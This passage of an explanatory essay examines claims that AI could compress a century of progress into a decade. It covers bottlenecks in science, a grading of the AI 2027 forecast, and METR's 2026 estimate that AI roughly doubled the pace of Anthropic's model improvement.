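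Other fields have their own bottlenecks. Particle physicists already have more theories than their data can test, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by speeding up work on a bigger accelerator. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond that abundant thinking would make every experiment more valuable, because researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing and analysing each one. They could also replace some experiments with simulations. This should help a great deal, but mainly where existing data already contains the answers.

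Laboratories, power stations and factories also take time to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots eventually to do this work and build more robots, but they concede that people would have to help make the first ones, so the start would be fairly gradual. Regulation could slow progress even where the technology works, and Amodei gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples. Governments or companies might also slow AI development on purpose, and the prediction of a century in a decade explicitly assumes that they won't agree to.

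MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that a century of progress could happen without any in medicine if mathematics, computer science and similar fields advanced enough, because the slowest field doesn't determine the average. This makes the claim less impressive, since most people who hear "a century in a decade" probably imagine broader progress. If a tenth of all research went a hundred times faster and the rest carried on as before, a decade would contain 1,000 years of progress in the fast fields and ten in the others, for an average of 109.

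Mathematics may be an early example, since it needs no laboratories. In late November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He wrote that Anthropic had since cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Even if mathematicians accept the result, it indicates little about how fast AI could advance fields that depend on experiments.

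### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells a similar story month by month. When introducing it, Kokotajlo and Lifland stressed that they were highly uncertain and hoped only that it would "rhyme with reality". In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI that is especially good at AI research and uses it to build better AI. A multiplier measures how much this speeds up progress in AI software. At 1.5, a week with AI produces as much progress as a week and a half without it. The multiplier reaches 1.9 at the end of 2026 and about 50 by September 2027, when OpenBrain makes roughly a year of progress every week. Superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027.

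AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks the scenario's numerical predictions and finds that progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about 20 billion dollars a year instead of the predicted 18 billion. The best score on a well-known programming test was well behind in mid-2025, at 74.5 per cent instead of 85. METR's time horizons were either on schedule or a third too slow, because the project's first published graph contained an error.

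The speed-up of AI research, which matters most to the story, scored lowest, at 17 per cent. According to a reply published by Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, the score was low mostly because the authors had revised their estimate of the initial speed-up, not necessarily because the speed-up had grown that slowly.

At 65 per cent of the original pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they adjusted this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They graded their own work, though they published the predictions and results. A bigger limitation is that the grades cover 2025, before the feedback loop in the story becomes strong, so even perfect grades would not show whether AI can speed up its own development fiftyfold.

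### How much AI sped up AI research in 2026

Early evidence about the loop was discouraging. In a randomized trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Models have improved a great deal since, but the trial is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of their speed. When Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, the median respondent said AI doubled their coding speed. AI Futures Project concluded that even this implied much less than a doubling for research overall, because researchers also wait for computing power to run their experiments.

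Anthropic had at first found no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress. Its estimates then rose. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

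The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, scores rise about as many points in one year as they previously did in two. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

This seems to conflict with Epoch's finding that the best public scores have risen at a steady pace since late 2024. Mowshowitz suggests this is because the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The speed-up also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

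METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported a much larger effect on their own work. They estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* With 12 and 1.7 as inputs, the bottleneck formula implies that about 55 per cent of the work hasn't sped up, which limits the total speedup to 1.8 times. If employees were really only three times as productive, that share would be 38 per cent and the limit 2.6. These figures are rough because the 12 describes the newest model,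 while the 1.7 is based on a whole year of scores. The share could also shrink, for example if AI became better at choosing which experiments to run.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck to further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". METR also reviewed a risk report Anthropic published in August and said that it "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic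 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

According to McCandlish, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own. That suggests Amodei's decade of compressed progress, which would start when powerful AI arrives, hasn't begun, although he had thought such AI might arrive as early as 2026. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had put the chance of it arriving by early 2027 at about 6 per cent.

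Other companies describe a similar trend but give less detail. The Random Archivist's personal newsletter, *2027*, reports that OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. In October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was already helping the company train and release models faster. Neither statement includes an estimate of the speedup.

METR's report had a large effect on AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group had moved its forecasts later over 2025, and in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) it began to move them earlier again. Then Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 put reality five months ahead of the original scenario. The scenario's figure of 1.9 for the end of 2026 represents a smaller speed-up, because it covers only software progress, while the 1.7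 also includes progress from additional computing power. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4 per cent.

All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues checked the date with several simple extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

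Much of this change depends on METR's central estimate. At the low end of METR's range, with the same 80 per cent due to AI, the AI-driven speed-up would be only about 1.24, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz. At the high end, it would be 2.6, and even 2027 might be too late.
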